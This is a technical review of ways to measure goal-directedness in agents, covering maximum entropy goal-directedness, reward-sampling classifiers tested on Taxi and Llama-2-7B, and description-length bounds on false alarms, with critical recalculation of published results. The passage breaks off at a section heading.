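A more recent experiment uses trained agents but doesn't produce a score. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) ask whether a system can pick out another agent by using its own decision-making as a model. On a 15-by-15 grid, they trained one agent to collect three pieces of food and another to reach the lower-left edge. A third system started with the food collector's network weights and was penalised for moving far from them. It learned to predict what happened on the grid while the second agent pursued its task and a decoy wandered at random.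 It then played the second agent's task itself. Across five runs, after 35 episodes, it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the system had implicitly detected the agent, since otherwise it couldn't have learned whom to imitate. That is plausible, but the decoy made the test easy. It moved at random, so a system that only tracked whatever was predictable would also have ignored it. A decoy that followed walls or ran in circles would have been a harder test, but they didn't include one.

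*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking a system's internal workings instead of comparing predictions. The check tests whether the system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about a partly hidden environment, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. An observer can't do this from a walk alone, because the check also requires knowing how the internal states change.

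One of the inventors of the agent-versus-device comparison has since questioned its assumption that agents and non-agents form well-defined classes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that the two can be separated in this way even in principle. As with the tailor-made rewards described earlier, every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some task, and McGregor and colleagues prove that no non-deterministic policy is. So if the circling triangle and the wall-follower follow fixed rules, each is a perfect agent for some task. On this view, they were labelled devices because the only goals considered were the four balloons.

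## Does maximum entropy goal-directedness rank optimal, noisy and random policies correctly?

Orseau and colleagues compared two models of a walk. MacDermott and colleagues keep only the goal-based model and compare it with uniform guessing. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), also models mistakes differently. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a serious mistake as a minor one, while the noisy optimiser behind MEG makes serious mistakes less often.

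### A mouse and a piece of cheese

MacDermott and colleagues introduce the measure with the example of a mouse that makes a single choice. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

A prediction of the mouse's choice from its goal has to include some level of competence. For each level of average utility, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, because a less random one would build in assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. For a single choice, that policy has the form

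P(action) = e^(β × utility of the action) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model chooses at random. As β grows it settles on the best action, and a negative β makes it favour the worst. The best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2, or about 0.69, at which the model, like the mouse, heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable with an infinite β, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, and no value of β predicts its choices better than uniform guessing. Its MEG is therefore zero, which is correct because it goes left wherever the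 cheese is.

Fitting β separately for each policy matters because utilities have no natural scale. If β were fixed at 1, the average log-probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would change it to −0.018, although the mouse would still want the same thing.

### Many choices in a row

In an MDP, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. The model of the noisy optimiser handles this with a "soft" value Q, which it computes from the last step backwards:

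Q(state, action) = the expected value of [reward + (1/β) ln Σ e^(β × Q(next state, next action))]

The sum runs over all the actions available in the next state. The logarithm acts as a blurred maximum. With a large β it is close to the value of the best next action, and with a small β it allows for the agent's later mistakes. The soft-optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). With four moves available, the definition of MEG is then

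MEG = the maximum over β of the average, over the policy's walks, of Σ [ln π_β(move made) − ln ¼]

where π_β is the soft-optimal policy and the sum runs over the steps of the walk.

The algorithm finds the best β by gradient ascent. The gradient at any β is the real policy's expected total reward minus the soft-optimal policy's, so β increases when the real policy earns more. Any local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, where the two policies have the same expected total reward.

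When we add up the log-probabilities along a walk, the intermediate values cancel on average, leaving β times the total reward minus a quantity that depends on β and the grid but not on the policy. So for a given reward function, MEG depends on a policy only through its average total reward. It equals the entropy (randomness) of the uniform policy minus that of the most random policy that earns the same average total reward.

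This means that known-utility MEG, the version for a given reward function, ranks policies that do better than chance in the same order as their average reward. That order is sensible, but average reward already provides it. MEG adds a scale in nats, with zero at chance.

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions and take the policy's highest score. Two policies with the same average reward can then get different scores, because the highest score for each may come from a different utility function.

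### What the definition guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG doesn't change when the utilities are multiplied by a nonzero number or shifted by a constant. MEG is never negative, since β = 0 is always available, and the uniform policy scores exactly zero. Its upper limit is the logarithm of the number of actions, summed over all decisions, and a policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function. If the agent's actions can't affect the utility, every policy earns the same utility and scores zero.

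The multiplier can be negative, so MEG doesn't distinguish optimisers from pessimisers. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, like one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely the agent's result is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely as consistently getting it. They add that anyone who disagrees can attach a minus sign to the score of a policy that does worse than random.

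When an agent's objective is known, the sign is worth reporting with the score, because it shows whether the agent seeks the objective or avoids it. The mouse has only four fixed rules to choose from: always left, always right, always towards the cheese and always away from it. The last two both get the maximum score. A mouse given one of the four rules at random therefore has an even chance of getting the maximum score, and half of the mice that get it avoid the cheese.

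One objection to MEG is that it guarantees an optimal policy the maximum score only when no other policy is optimal. Two flawless planners can therefore get different scores if one's task has several equally good solutions. The defence is that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness. A walker is unlikely to follow an optimal policy by accident if there is only one, and more likely to if there are many. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal, and it would be absurd to call them all maximally goal-directed.

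That defence is convincing, but it limits what the score can be used for. Ties lower a perfect walker's score, as they did on the eight-by-eight grid, because a step with two equally good moves that lead to the same place saves 0.69 nats instead of 1.39. A low score may therefore mean that the task was easy rather than that the agent was poor, so scores from different tasks aren't comparable as measures of competence.

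The score is a continuous function of average reward, so it doesn't jump when a policy falls just short of optimal, but it does drop steeply. Its slope against average reward is β, which is infinite for a perfect policy. A mouse that misses the cheese once in a hundred tries scores 0.64 instead of 0.69, a drop of 8 per cent.

### Which goals count

MEG does not penalize utility functions for being complicated. Its only safeguard against utility functions that merely copy the policy is the rule that they may depend on the squares the agent visits but not on its moves. A language model's moves are the text it outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring the model's goal-directedness with respect to that text would reveal little.

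Even when the utility function can reward only squares, a random policy can score close to the maximum. Suppose a walker on a windless grid follows a fixed table of randomly chosen moves. At each new square, the table has a one in four chance of sending it straight back to the square it came from, after which it moves between the two forever. A utility function that rewards only those two squares predicts this perfectly because, away from the walls, the table's move is the only one from each square that keeps the walker on the pair. Over a long walk, the score approaches the maximum of 1.39 nats per step.

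Subtracting the description length of the utility function from the score wouldn't fix this. An eight-by-eight grid has 112 pairs of neighbouring squares, so specifying one pair takes 4.7 nats, and the walker gains that much in four steps. The score comes from repetition, as it did for the 200-step walk in the first section.

A score can also be too low if the experimenter leaves out a variable that the agent pursues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the agent has no goal. If an agent receives its goal as an instruction, the variables should include that instruction. Otherwise an agent that goes left or right on command could look aimless.

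A further theorem makes the choice somewhat easier. If an agent's actions can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, and the agent has no other information about the outcome, then it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an experimenter doesn't have to follow the consequences of its actions indefinitely.

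### Noisy walkers beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. At each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind pushes the agent one extra square up, so the safe route dips away from the cliff.

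The walk continues after the agent reaches the goal. The software library imitation, whose algorithm they adapted, has a tutorial called *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that uses a seven-column version of the grid and walks of exactly 40 steps. The best walk earns 334 points, which corresponds to six steps at −1 and 34 in the goal, so a good agent spends most of its time staying in the goal.

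In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG in two ways for ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. Known-utility MEG uses the grid's own reward. Unknown-utility MEG uses a small neural network to represent utility functions over squares and searches for the best one. The table gives its average over several runs from different random starting points.

| ε | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
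|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The order is what a sound measure should give, apart from a tiny rise at the end of the known-utility column. That rise could come from a flaw in the fit or from the missing sign. A walker with a faint preference for the goal may leave the safe starting column, get blown onto the cliff and earn slightly less than a random walker. MEG would count that shortfall as evidence of a goal. The experiment doesn't include a fully random policy, but the definition gives it exactly zero, at least when MEG is calculated from the policy itself rather than from a small sample of its walks.

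The sizes of the scores are harder to accept. In MacDermott and colleagues' other experiment, with the same reward and no noise, the optimal policy scores 37.8 nats for the known utility and 34.3 for the unknown one. If the settings were otherwise the same, moving at random on a tenth of the steps lowers the unknown-utility score by about a quarter and the known-utility score by 94 per cent.

The unknown-utility score should fall by about a quarter when ε = 0.1, as it does. The agent then makes its preferred move 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the other three 2.5 per cent of the time. An observer who knew the preferred move in every square could predict the agent's moves better than uniform guessing by 1.04 nats a step, compared with 1.39 if the agent never slipped. The unpredictability of the slips therefore accounts for the whole fall in the unknown-utility score, but for only a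 small part of the fall in the known-utility score.

Part of the remaining loss arises because a soft-optimal policy makes worse mistakes less often. In the goal corner, moving up or right pushes the agent against a wall and keeps it there. Moving left puts it on the cliff, which gives 20 points less for that step. Moving down loses about 8 points on average, because the wind sometimes cancels the move. The ε-greedy agent makes each mistake on 2.5 per cent of steps, and no soft-optimal policy with this reward can match both rates. If β is low enough for the policy to move onto the cliff at the right rate, it also moves down on about one step in seven.

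The best β is the one at which the model's average reward matches the agent's. In this corner that takes a β of roughly 0.2, at which the model moves left on fewer than 1 per cent of steps and down on 7 or 8 per cent. The model therefore assigns very low probability to the agent's moves onto the cliff and predicts far too many harmless errors. The unknown-utility version can avoid this problem by using a utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff.

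But this mismatch is too small to explain a score of 2.4. By the same rough calculation, the noisy agent still saves about 0.45 nats per step in the corner, about two-thirds of the perfect agent's 0.69. The route to the goal takes about a dozen steps and can account for at most 17 of the perfect agent's 37.8 nats, so about 20 must come from its time in the goal. If the noisy agent kept two-thirds of those, it would still have at least 10 nats.

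MacDermott and colleagues don't comment on the gap. Shorter walks in the noise experiment would explain some of it, but those walks must have had at least 26 steps to reach 26.1 nats at 1.04 nats a step. The fitting of β may also have stopped before reaching the best value, and any other value gives a score that is too low. Until someone recalculates these values, the known-utility column supports the ranking of the noisy policies but is weak evidence of how much noise should lower the score.

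### A wider goal

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used only optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal. They extended it from the corner along the top row and the right-hand column, making it one, two, three or four squares long in each direction.

| Length of the goal region | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
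| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They attribute the fall in the known-utility score to more policies succeeding as the goal gets easier, which makes success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the goal is only the corner square, two of the four moves keep the agent on it, and each step there saves 0.69 nats. When the goal also includes the squares next to the corner, all four moves from the corner keep the agent in the goal, so a step there saves nothing. Because the agent spends most of its walk in the goal, its score falls by more than two-fifths, although it acts optimally in both cases.

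The rise from 16.8 to 18.9 doesn't fit this explanation, and MacDermott and colleagues give no reason for it. But widening a goal can raise the score. Suppose a walker makes two moves on an open grid and earns a point for each move that ends in the goal, which is the square diagonally up and to the right of the start. The walker can go right then up, or up then right, so an optimal walk saves 2 ln 4 − ln 2 = 2.08 nats. Now add the square directly to the right of the start to the goal. Going right then up earns two points, and no other walk does as well. The task is easier, but the optimal walk is now unique and saves the full 2 ln 4 = 2.77 nats.

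Something similar may happen in CliffWorld, where a longer goal region lets the agent start earning reward sooner if it takes the right route. Incomplete fitting is another possible explanation. The best β for an optimal policy is infinite, so gradient ascent can only approach the true score from below, and it may have stopped further from that score for some goals than for others.

The unknown-utility score stays between 32 and 35 throughout. MacDermott and colleagues' maps of where the agent goes show that even with the longest goal region, the agent consistently heads for the same part of it. A utility function that rewards only the squares in that part predicts the agent better than the real reward does, because fewer policies do well on it.

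This is a fair description of the behaviour, but the experimenter knows that the agent wasn't solving for the narrower goal. Some of the difference may also come from tie-breaking. Once inside the region, the agent loses no reward by moving around within it. A planner that always breaks ties in the same way stays in a few squares and gets a high unknown-utility score, while one that breaks ties at random roams more widely and should get a lower score. Their known-utility scores would be identical, because both earn the maximum reward.

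For the single goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, which should be impossible if the network can represent the real reward. That reward depends only on the agent's square, so it is one of the utility functions being considered, and the best of them can't score lower than it does. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that with a neural network the algorithm may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound. The spread between runs is also about five times as large here as for the wider goals, which suggests that some runs fitted badly. By default, the algorithm in the imitation library stops after 1,000 rounds even if it hasn't converged.

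A reward function can fit an agent's behaviour well without matching the agent's real goal. In the imitation tutorial, a network learned a reward from the behaviour of a near-optimal agent. A second agent using the learned reward earned 324.8 points on average, compared with 325.1 for the original, but the learned reward was quite different from the real one. It was almost as high for the squares beneath the goal as for the goal itself, because the wind would soon carry the agent up from them. A reward that was only a linear function of the square's coordinates fitted far worse, and the agent using it earned 116 points. An experimenter who allowed MEG only linear utility functions would therefore underrate a nearly perfect agent.

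The two experiments use one grid of one size, and the policies were calculated directly rather than trained. No policy was a reflex, a constant action or a random table. MacDermott and colleagues ran everything on a laptop and expect the method to need far more computation in larger environments, since it must solve the environment again whenever β or the utility function changes. The method also measures only the situations that a policy reaches, so two policies that differ in a single move at the start can get very different scores.

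No later publication appears to have repeated these experiments or applied MEG to other agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites MEG but instead compares its agents' actions with an optimal policy. It also tests agents in altered environments and with several goals, and looks for signs of the goal in the model's internal representations. MacDermott and colleagues had also planned to study networks' internals, by making the utility function depend on a network's hidden states instead of on squares in a grid.

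## Do classifiers built from sampled rewards recognise trained agents and planners?

MEG requires a new search for the best-fitting utility function every time someone scores a policy. Xu and Rivera do the heavy computation in advance, when they train their classifier. The idea first appeared in a forum post by Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. Of the three estimators, only the classifier has published scores for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

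### Odds as code lengths

The policies come from three sources. The random source picks an action for each state by lot. The dense source gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and then solves for an optimal policy. The sparse source does the same but leaves many transitions without a reward. To score a policy, an experimenter picks two of these sources and computes

score = P(policy | more goal-directed source) / P(policy | less goal-directed source)

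If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from each source, then by Bayes' rule this ratio equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability an ideal classifier assigns to the policy having come from the more goal-directed source.

The ratio again corresponds to a difference in code length. With ten states and four actions there are 4^10 policies, so the random source uses 20 bits to encode any of them. If a policy is optimal for one in a thousand random reward functions, the dense source encodes it in about 10 bits. This saves 10 bits, so the classifier should give odds of about a thousand to one in favour of the dense source.

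The sparse rewards are meant to stand in for goals with short descriptions, but their own descriptions aren't very short. Ten states with four actions each give 40 transitions. Specifying which one carries a reward takes 5.3 bits, but specifying which 20 do takes 37, even before giving the amounts. Xu, Ngo and Soto draw the number of rewarded transitions uniformly from one to all of them, so the average is about 20. A typical "sparse" reward function would therefore take more bits to write down than the policy it is supposed to explain. Xu, Ngo and Soto considered favouring smaller numbers of rewarded transitions but weren't sure how to do it in a principled way.

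The dense source has a different weakness when an agent cares only about its next reward. The four rewards available in each state are independent random numbers, so each move is equally likely to be the best one, and the optimal policies are spread exactly as evenly as random ones. Every policy then scores zero bits, even one that pursues its reward perfectly. The dense source can differ from the random one only if agents look beyond their next reward. Xu and Rivera also argue that short-sighted policies should score low, and they count this in the measure's favour because they worry mainly about agents with long-term goals.

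### Ten states and four actions

For the first test, Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs, each with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the agent in the same state. They found an optimal policy for a sparse random reward in half of the MDPs and generated random policies for the other half. Then they trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups without giving them the rewards.

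The classifiers used hand-picked features. The number of self-loops the policy took was the most predictive, followed by the number of onward transitions available in the states it visited, then how long it took to start repeating itself. Policies that came from a reward had fewer self-loops and more onward transitions. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

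Self-loops work so well as a feature because staying in a state forever is optimal only if the agent can reach nothing much better. An optimal policy therefore usually stays put in very few states, whereas a random policy does so in at least a quarter of them on average. Counting self-loops is a decent way to tell the two groups apart, but it is weak evidence about any particular policy. If exactly one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop, about 24 per cent of random policies have at most one self-loop, so they look optimal by this feature even though they were made without a reward.

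Xu and Rivera think the features support their measure because earlier theory links them to pursuing goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, more reward functions favour going where there are more options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that when later rewards count as much as early ones, optimal policies tend to head for larger sets of cycles. These theorems describe what optimal policies are usually like, but they don't imply that a policy with the same features is pursuing anything, and a score relies on that inference.

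Whether a goal-directed policy takes more or fewer self-loops than a random one also depends on the environment. If only one state carries a reward, as in an example in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, an optimal policy goes there and stays. In the ten-state MDPs that is one self-loop, still fewer than a random policy takes. In an environment with few opportunities to stay put, a random policy would hardly ever take a self-loop, so taking one would distinguish the goal-seeker. A comment under *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* raises a related problem, that measuring how soon a policy repeats itself fails where "do nothing" is a default action, because a random policy then enters a loop at once.

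A classifier for the other comparison, sparse against dense, failed on the same MDPs. Xu, Ngo and Soto weren't very surprised, since the two kinds of reward had given nearly equal results. But this comparison matters most for compression, because only the sparse source favours reward functions with short descriptions. Comparing dense with random tests only whether some reward function explains the policy, however long its description.

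The method also struggled when the MDPs had less structure. With random transition probabilities, 10,000 random reward functions produced optimal policies that looked almost evenly spread, and the most common policy turned up between one and three times. If the spread really is even, a perfect classifier would give a planner and a random table the same score. These counts are weak evidence of an even spread, though, because with a million possible policies, 10,000 draws would rarely produce any policy more than three times even if only a fifth of the policies were ever optimal. Random MDPs with deterministic transitions gave a similar but slightly weaker result, so the success of the first test seems to have depended heavily on the self-loops that the experimenters built in.

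### Teaching a taxi to drive

Taxi-v3 is a standard practice problem for reinforcement learning. A taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger from one marked place and deliver them to another. The problem has 500 states and six actions (four moves, pick up and drop off). A correct delivery earns 20 points, an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off loses 10, and any other step loses 1.

The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table (a Q-table) of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. After training, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. Optimal policies are hard to compute for larger problems, so this test used trained policies instead of the exactly optimal ones from the toy test.

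In the project's first round of Taxi experiments, in April 2024, the experimenters trained 50 agents on dense random rewards and 50 on rewards given only in terminal states, where an episode ends. Each agent had 1,000 episodes of training. A graph neural network, which takes in the map of states and transitions along with the policy, then learned to tell the two groups apart. Training it was unreliable, and only about one run in eight converged. The experimenters collected the successful networks and used them to rate three sets of policies:

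- agents trained for 20,000 episodes on Taxi's own reward, which drove almost optimally
- planners that used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible sequences of moves before choosing one, with the trained agents' tables as a guide
- trained agents in which the experimenters had changed 70 to 80 actions at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops

They expected high ratings for the trained agents, perhaps higher ones for the planners, and lower ones for the corrupted policies. They reported that the ratings matched these expectations. The classifier sees only a table of moves, so the planners' high ratings are not evidence that it detects planning itself.

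### More training, lower ratings

The experimenters next varied how long the Taxi agents trained. Up to roughly 10,000 episodes, the agents looked like those trained on sparse rewards, as hoped. Beyond that, the rating began to fall. The agents in the main test had trained for 20,000 episodes, so they were already past that point.

The likely cause is that the classifier learned only from policies trained for 1,000 episodes. After so few, many of the taxi's choices in rarely visited states are still haphazard, and further training makes them less so. A table trained for 20,000 episodes may resemble neither group in the training data, in which case its rating is an extrapolation. The experimenters drew a similar conclusion and worried that classifying a model would take about as much computation as training it.

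This is a serious fault in a score meant to rank agents. The score should rise, or at least hold steady, as an agent gets better at its task, but here a stronger agent can rank below a weaker one. If the score fell, an observer couldn't tell whether the agent had become less goal-directed or had merely surpassed the reference policies. Xu, Ngo and Soto had hoped eventually to track such a score while training a frontier model and to stop when it reached a certain level, but with this fault the score could fall as the model became more capable.

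Giving every reference policy more episodes would only postpone the problem. Matching the policies by performance would make more sense, so that a trained agent earning 95 per cent of the possible reward is compared with reference policies that earn 95 per cent on their own rewards. The experimenters suggested something like this afterwards but didn't try it.

They also tried CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. This makes a reward attached to a few exact states useless, and drawing rewards as the agent goes along makes the sparse source indistinguishable from the dense one. Dividing the states into coarse blocks might help, but they left that for later.

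### The second round

Xu and Rivera presented a revised version at a NeurIPS workshop later in 2024. The Taxi experiments are in its appendix, and their results are quite different. The reference policies were now trained for 10,000 episodes, and the sparse source rewarded 1 per cent of the states, or five out of 500. To keep the classifiers from detecting traces of Q-learning, Xu and Rivera mixed policies made by tree search into half of the training data.

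Each rating is an average over 30 to 40 classifiers, not all of them good. The best had a test loss below 0.2, the loss a classifier gets if it always gives the right answer a probability of 82 per cent. But any classifier with a loss below 0.6 was eligible, which corresponds to a probability of 55 per cent, and a coin flip gives a loss of 0.69. The test set also contained only about 20 policies, because about a fifth of the 50 in each group were held back.

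| Policies | What the experimenters expected | First round, sparse against dense | Second round, sparse against dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Taxi's reward | High | Sparse at first, then falling with training beyond about 10,000 episodes | Strongly dense at every training length |
| Tree-search planners | High | As expected | Dense, with less confidence |
| 70–80 actions corrupted | Lower | As expected | About the same as intact policies |
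| Half of the staying moves replaced | Lower | Not tested | More strongly dense than the trained agents |

The ratings of Taxi agents no longer fell with more training, because they were near zero throughout. Xu and Rivera trained one set of agents, typically for a few hundred episodes, and another for tens of thousands. They take the steady ratings as a sign that a classifier trained on policies that take little compute to produce also works on policies that take much more. That is hard to accept, since ratings already at the bottom of the scale cannot fall.

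The paper offers an explanation for the low ratings. A taxi can earn the reward for a delivery only once per episode, while an agent with a random sparse reward can find a rewarded state and collect points there repeatedly. A good taxi driver therefore doesn't behave like the sparse reference policies. This is plausible, but if it is right, the high ratings in the first round were wrong, and the decline with training brought them closer to the correct answer. Knowing an agent's reward doesn't settle where the agent belongs on a scale from dense to sparse. The scale also shifts with the sparsity setting. When that setting was changed, apparently to rewards in 10 per cent of the states, all the policies moved closer to the sparse end.

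The other classifier, dense against random, clearly classified the Taxi agents as goal-directed, but this is weak evidence that it recognises trained agents. To avoid numerical problems, Xu and Rivera used agents trained for only ten episodes. Taxi-v3 ends an episode after 200 steps, so ten episodes can update at most 2,000 of the table's 3,000 entries, most of them only slightly. Such an agent has hardly begun to learn where passengers go. The classifier may have detected only that the agent's table didn't look random. For example, in states the agent never visited, all six estimates are still equal, and a fixed tie rule will choose the same action every time.

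### What the classifiers respond to

The corruption test relies on a definition of coherence by the researcher John Wentworth. A policy is coherent if one can assign values to the states so that every move leads to the highest-valued state within reach. The comments under *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* give the example of a policy that goes from state A to state B when it could have stayed in A, and from B to A when it could have stayed in B. This policy is incoherent because each state would have to be worth more than the other.

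Changing 70 to 80 of a policy's 500 actions at random should introduce many such contradictions, but in the second round it left the ratings roughly unchanged. Xu and Rivera then swapped south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off across the whole policy. This made the taxi drive the wrong way everywhere, but the ratings still didn't change.

The swap mostly preserves where the taxi stays put, because an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off leaves it in place either way. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays in a state. Another of their tests supports this. They took trained policies and, in about half of the states where the taxi stayed put, replaced the action with one that moved it. An agent with rewards attached to states should stay in the good ones, so this change should have made the policies look less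 goal-directed. Instead, the dense-against-random classifier rated them as more goal-directed than the Taxi agents.

So the feature that did best in the ten-state MDPs was a confounder in Taxi. Optimising a reward does produce this feature, but a classifier trained only to separate two groups of policies can rely on it without learning anything harder. An exact likelihood ratio wouldn't have this problem, because it depends on how many reward functions make the particular policy optimal. The classifier approximates that ratio, and nobody has checked the approximation against the exact value, even on MDPs small enough to compute it.

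Xu and Rivera also questioned Wentworth's definition. If rewards arrive only in the distant future, the value of an action should equal the value of the best action in the next state, apart from discounting. They measured the gap between the two while a Taxi agent trained and found that it grew. This result has little bearing on the definition, because Taxi gives a reward or penalty at every step. In a perfectly learned value table, the gap equals that reward or penalty, which is 1 point for an ordinary move and 10 for an illegal pick-up. A table that starts with zeros has no gap, so the gap has to grow as the agent learns.

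The paper's appendix is a better guide to these results than its main text, which makes stronger claims. The main text states that the classifiers measure goal-directedness consistently and don't overfit to confounding variables, but the appendix describes the Taxi results as inconclusive and the failed corruption test as evidence against proper generalisation.

### From rewards to language models

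Xu and Rivera applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, an open language model released by Meta in 2023. They fine-tuned copies of it on worked mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others feedback on a single random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by the models' internal activations. On copies fine-tuned with a different set of mathematics problems, it correctly ranked those with feedback on one token as the most sparse, followed by those with feedback on ten tokens and then those with feedback on all tokens. Accuracy reached just over 70 per cent for the dense models.

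The transfer between datasets is a better result than anything in Taxi, but it is only weakly connected to goals. All the copies had the same objective, to predict the next token of a solution, and differed only in how much feedback they got during training. Less feedback makes updates noisier, and the classifier may have detected the traces of that noise in the network. This explanation would also place models trained on ten tokens in the middle. Xu and Rivera accept that the classifier may be overfitting to the fine-tuning process.

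In a further check, the classifier labelled a model trained by direct preference optimization as sparse, with about 66 per cent accuracy. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Xu and Rivera count it as sparse because each text yields only one update. They didn't compare models that received the same amount of feedback for different objectives, which would be a more telling control.

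## How often does random behaviour earn a score by luck?

Xu and Rivera's random policies were fixed tables, while Orseau and colleagues' random walker drew a new move at every step. A score can pass one of these controls and fail the other.

A walker that draws a new random move at each step has no pattern to find, however long the observer watches. A walker that follows a fixed random table repeats its move whenever it returns to a square, so an observer who recorded the first move can predict the later ones. If the walker never returns to a square, the two kinds of record are indistinguishable, which is why the random table on the eight-by-eight grid caused no problems.

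On an open grid without wind, each new square may send the walker straight back, so on average it uses at most five entries before it begins to loop. Uniform guessing takes 400 bits to encode 200 moves, but only about 10 of those bits record random choices.

A fairer baseline for this control assigns 2 bits to the first move from each square and none to repeats of that move. This total matches the probability of the record when the table is filled in at random. The baseline doesn't work for the other control, because it gives probability zero to any record in which the walker makes different moves from the same square, so a tester needs both baselines.

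### The limit on luck

No code can give short descriptions to many records, because there aren't many short descriptions. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses this to show that a code fixed in advance shortens at most a fraction 2^−k of all coin-toss sequences by more than k bits. Such a code therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening a random coin-toss sequence by more than 20 bits.

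The same limit holds for a walker that moves at random. Each record x of n moves then has probability P(x) = 4^−n. A code that describes x in L(x) bits gives it a weight Q(x) = 2^−L(x), and in any code that a decoder can read, the weights of all possible records add up to at most 1. The saving over uniform guessing is S = 2n − L(x), so 2^S = Q(x)/P(x). Averaged over random records, this is

average of 2^S = Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) ≤ 1

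Markov's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^−k. Therefore

P(saving of k bits or more) ≤ 2^−k

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, call this the no-hypercompression inequality. It holds for a walk of any length and for any code, goal-based or not, as long as the tester fixed the code before seeing the behaviour. It directly gives a table of thresholds.

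| Tolerated rate of false alarms | Saving required (bits) | Saving required (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 13.8 |

A tester who scores 100 agents and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm raises the threshold by log₂ 100 bits, to 11.0.

These thresholds are conservative. On the eight-by-eight grid, a random table saves 4.3 bits only if it has about 18 slips or fewer, and the typical number is 35. Eighteen is more than four standard deviations below the average, so far fewer than one in 20 random tables save that much. Orseau and colleagues' 100-step random walk also stayed below the thresholds.

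The tester can also decide to collect more data after seeing a result, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. If a first walk saves 3 bits, which is promising but below the threshold, the tester may record a second walk and add its saving to the first. Grünwald and Roos note that the guarantee still holds when the decision to continue depends on the first result.

Passing the threshold rules out luck, but it doesn't show that an agent has a goal. The "always right" policy had no goal, yet it saved 25 bits over uniform guessing, far more than a random walker would save by luck.

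The proof also requires the baseline to be a single fixed probability distribution. Grünwald and Roos warn that the bound can fail when the baseline stands for a whole family of rules, as Orseau and colleagues' device model does. For example, the goal-free code from the eight-by-eight grid uses 15.5 bits to describe "always right". A rival code that gives half its weight to "always right" describes it in 1 bit, so it beats the baseline by 14.5 bits every time, even though "always right" is one of the rules the baseline is supposed to cover. Grünwald and Roos describe a way to choose the baseline's weights so that the bound holds for every rule in the family, but nobody appears to have tried it on a measure of goal-directedness.

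### The best of 64 goals

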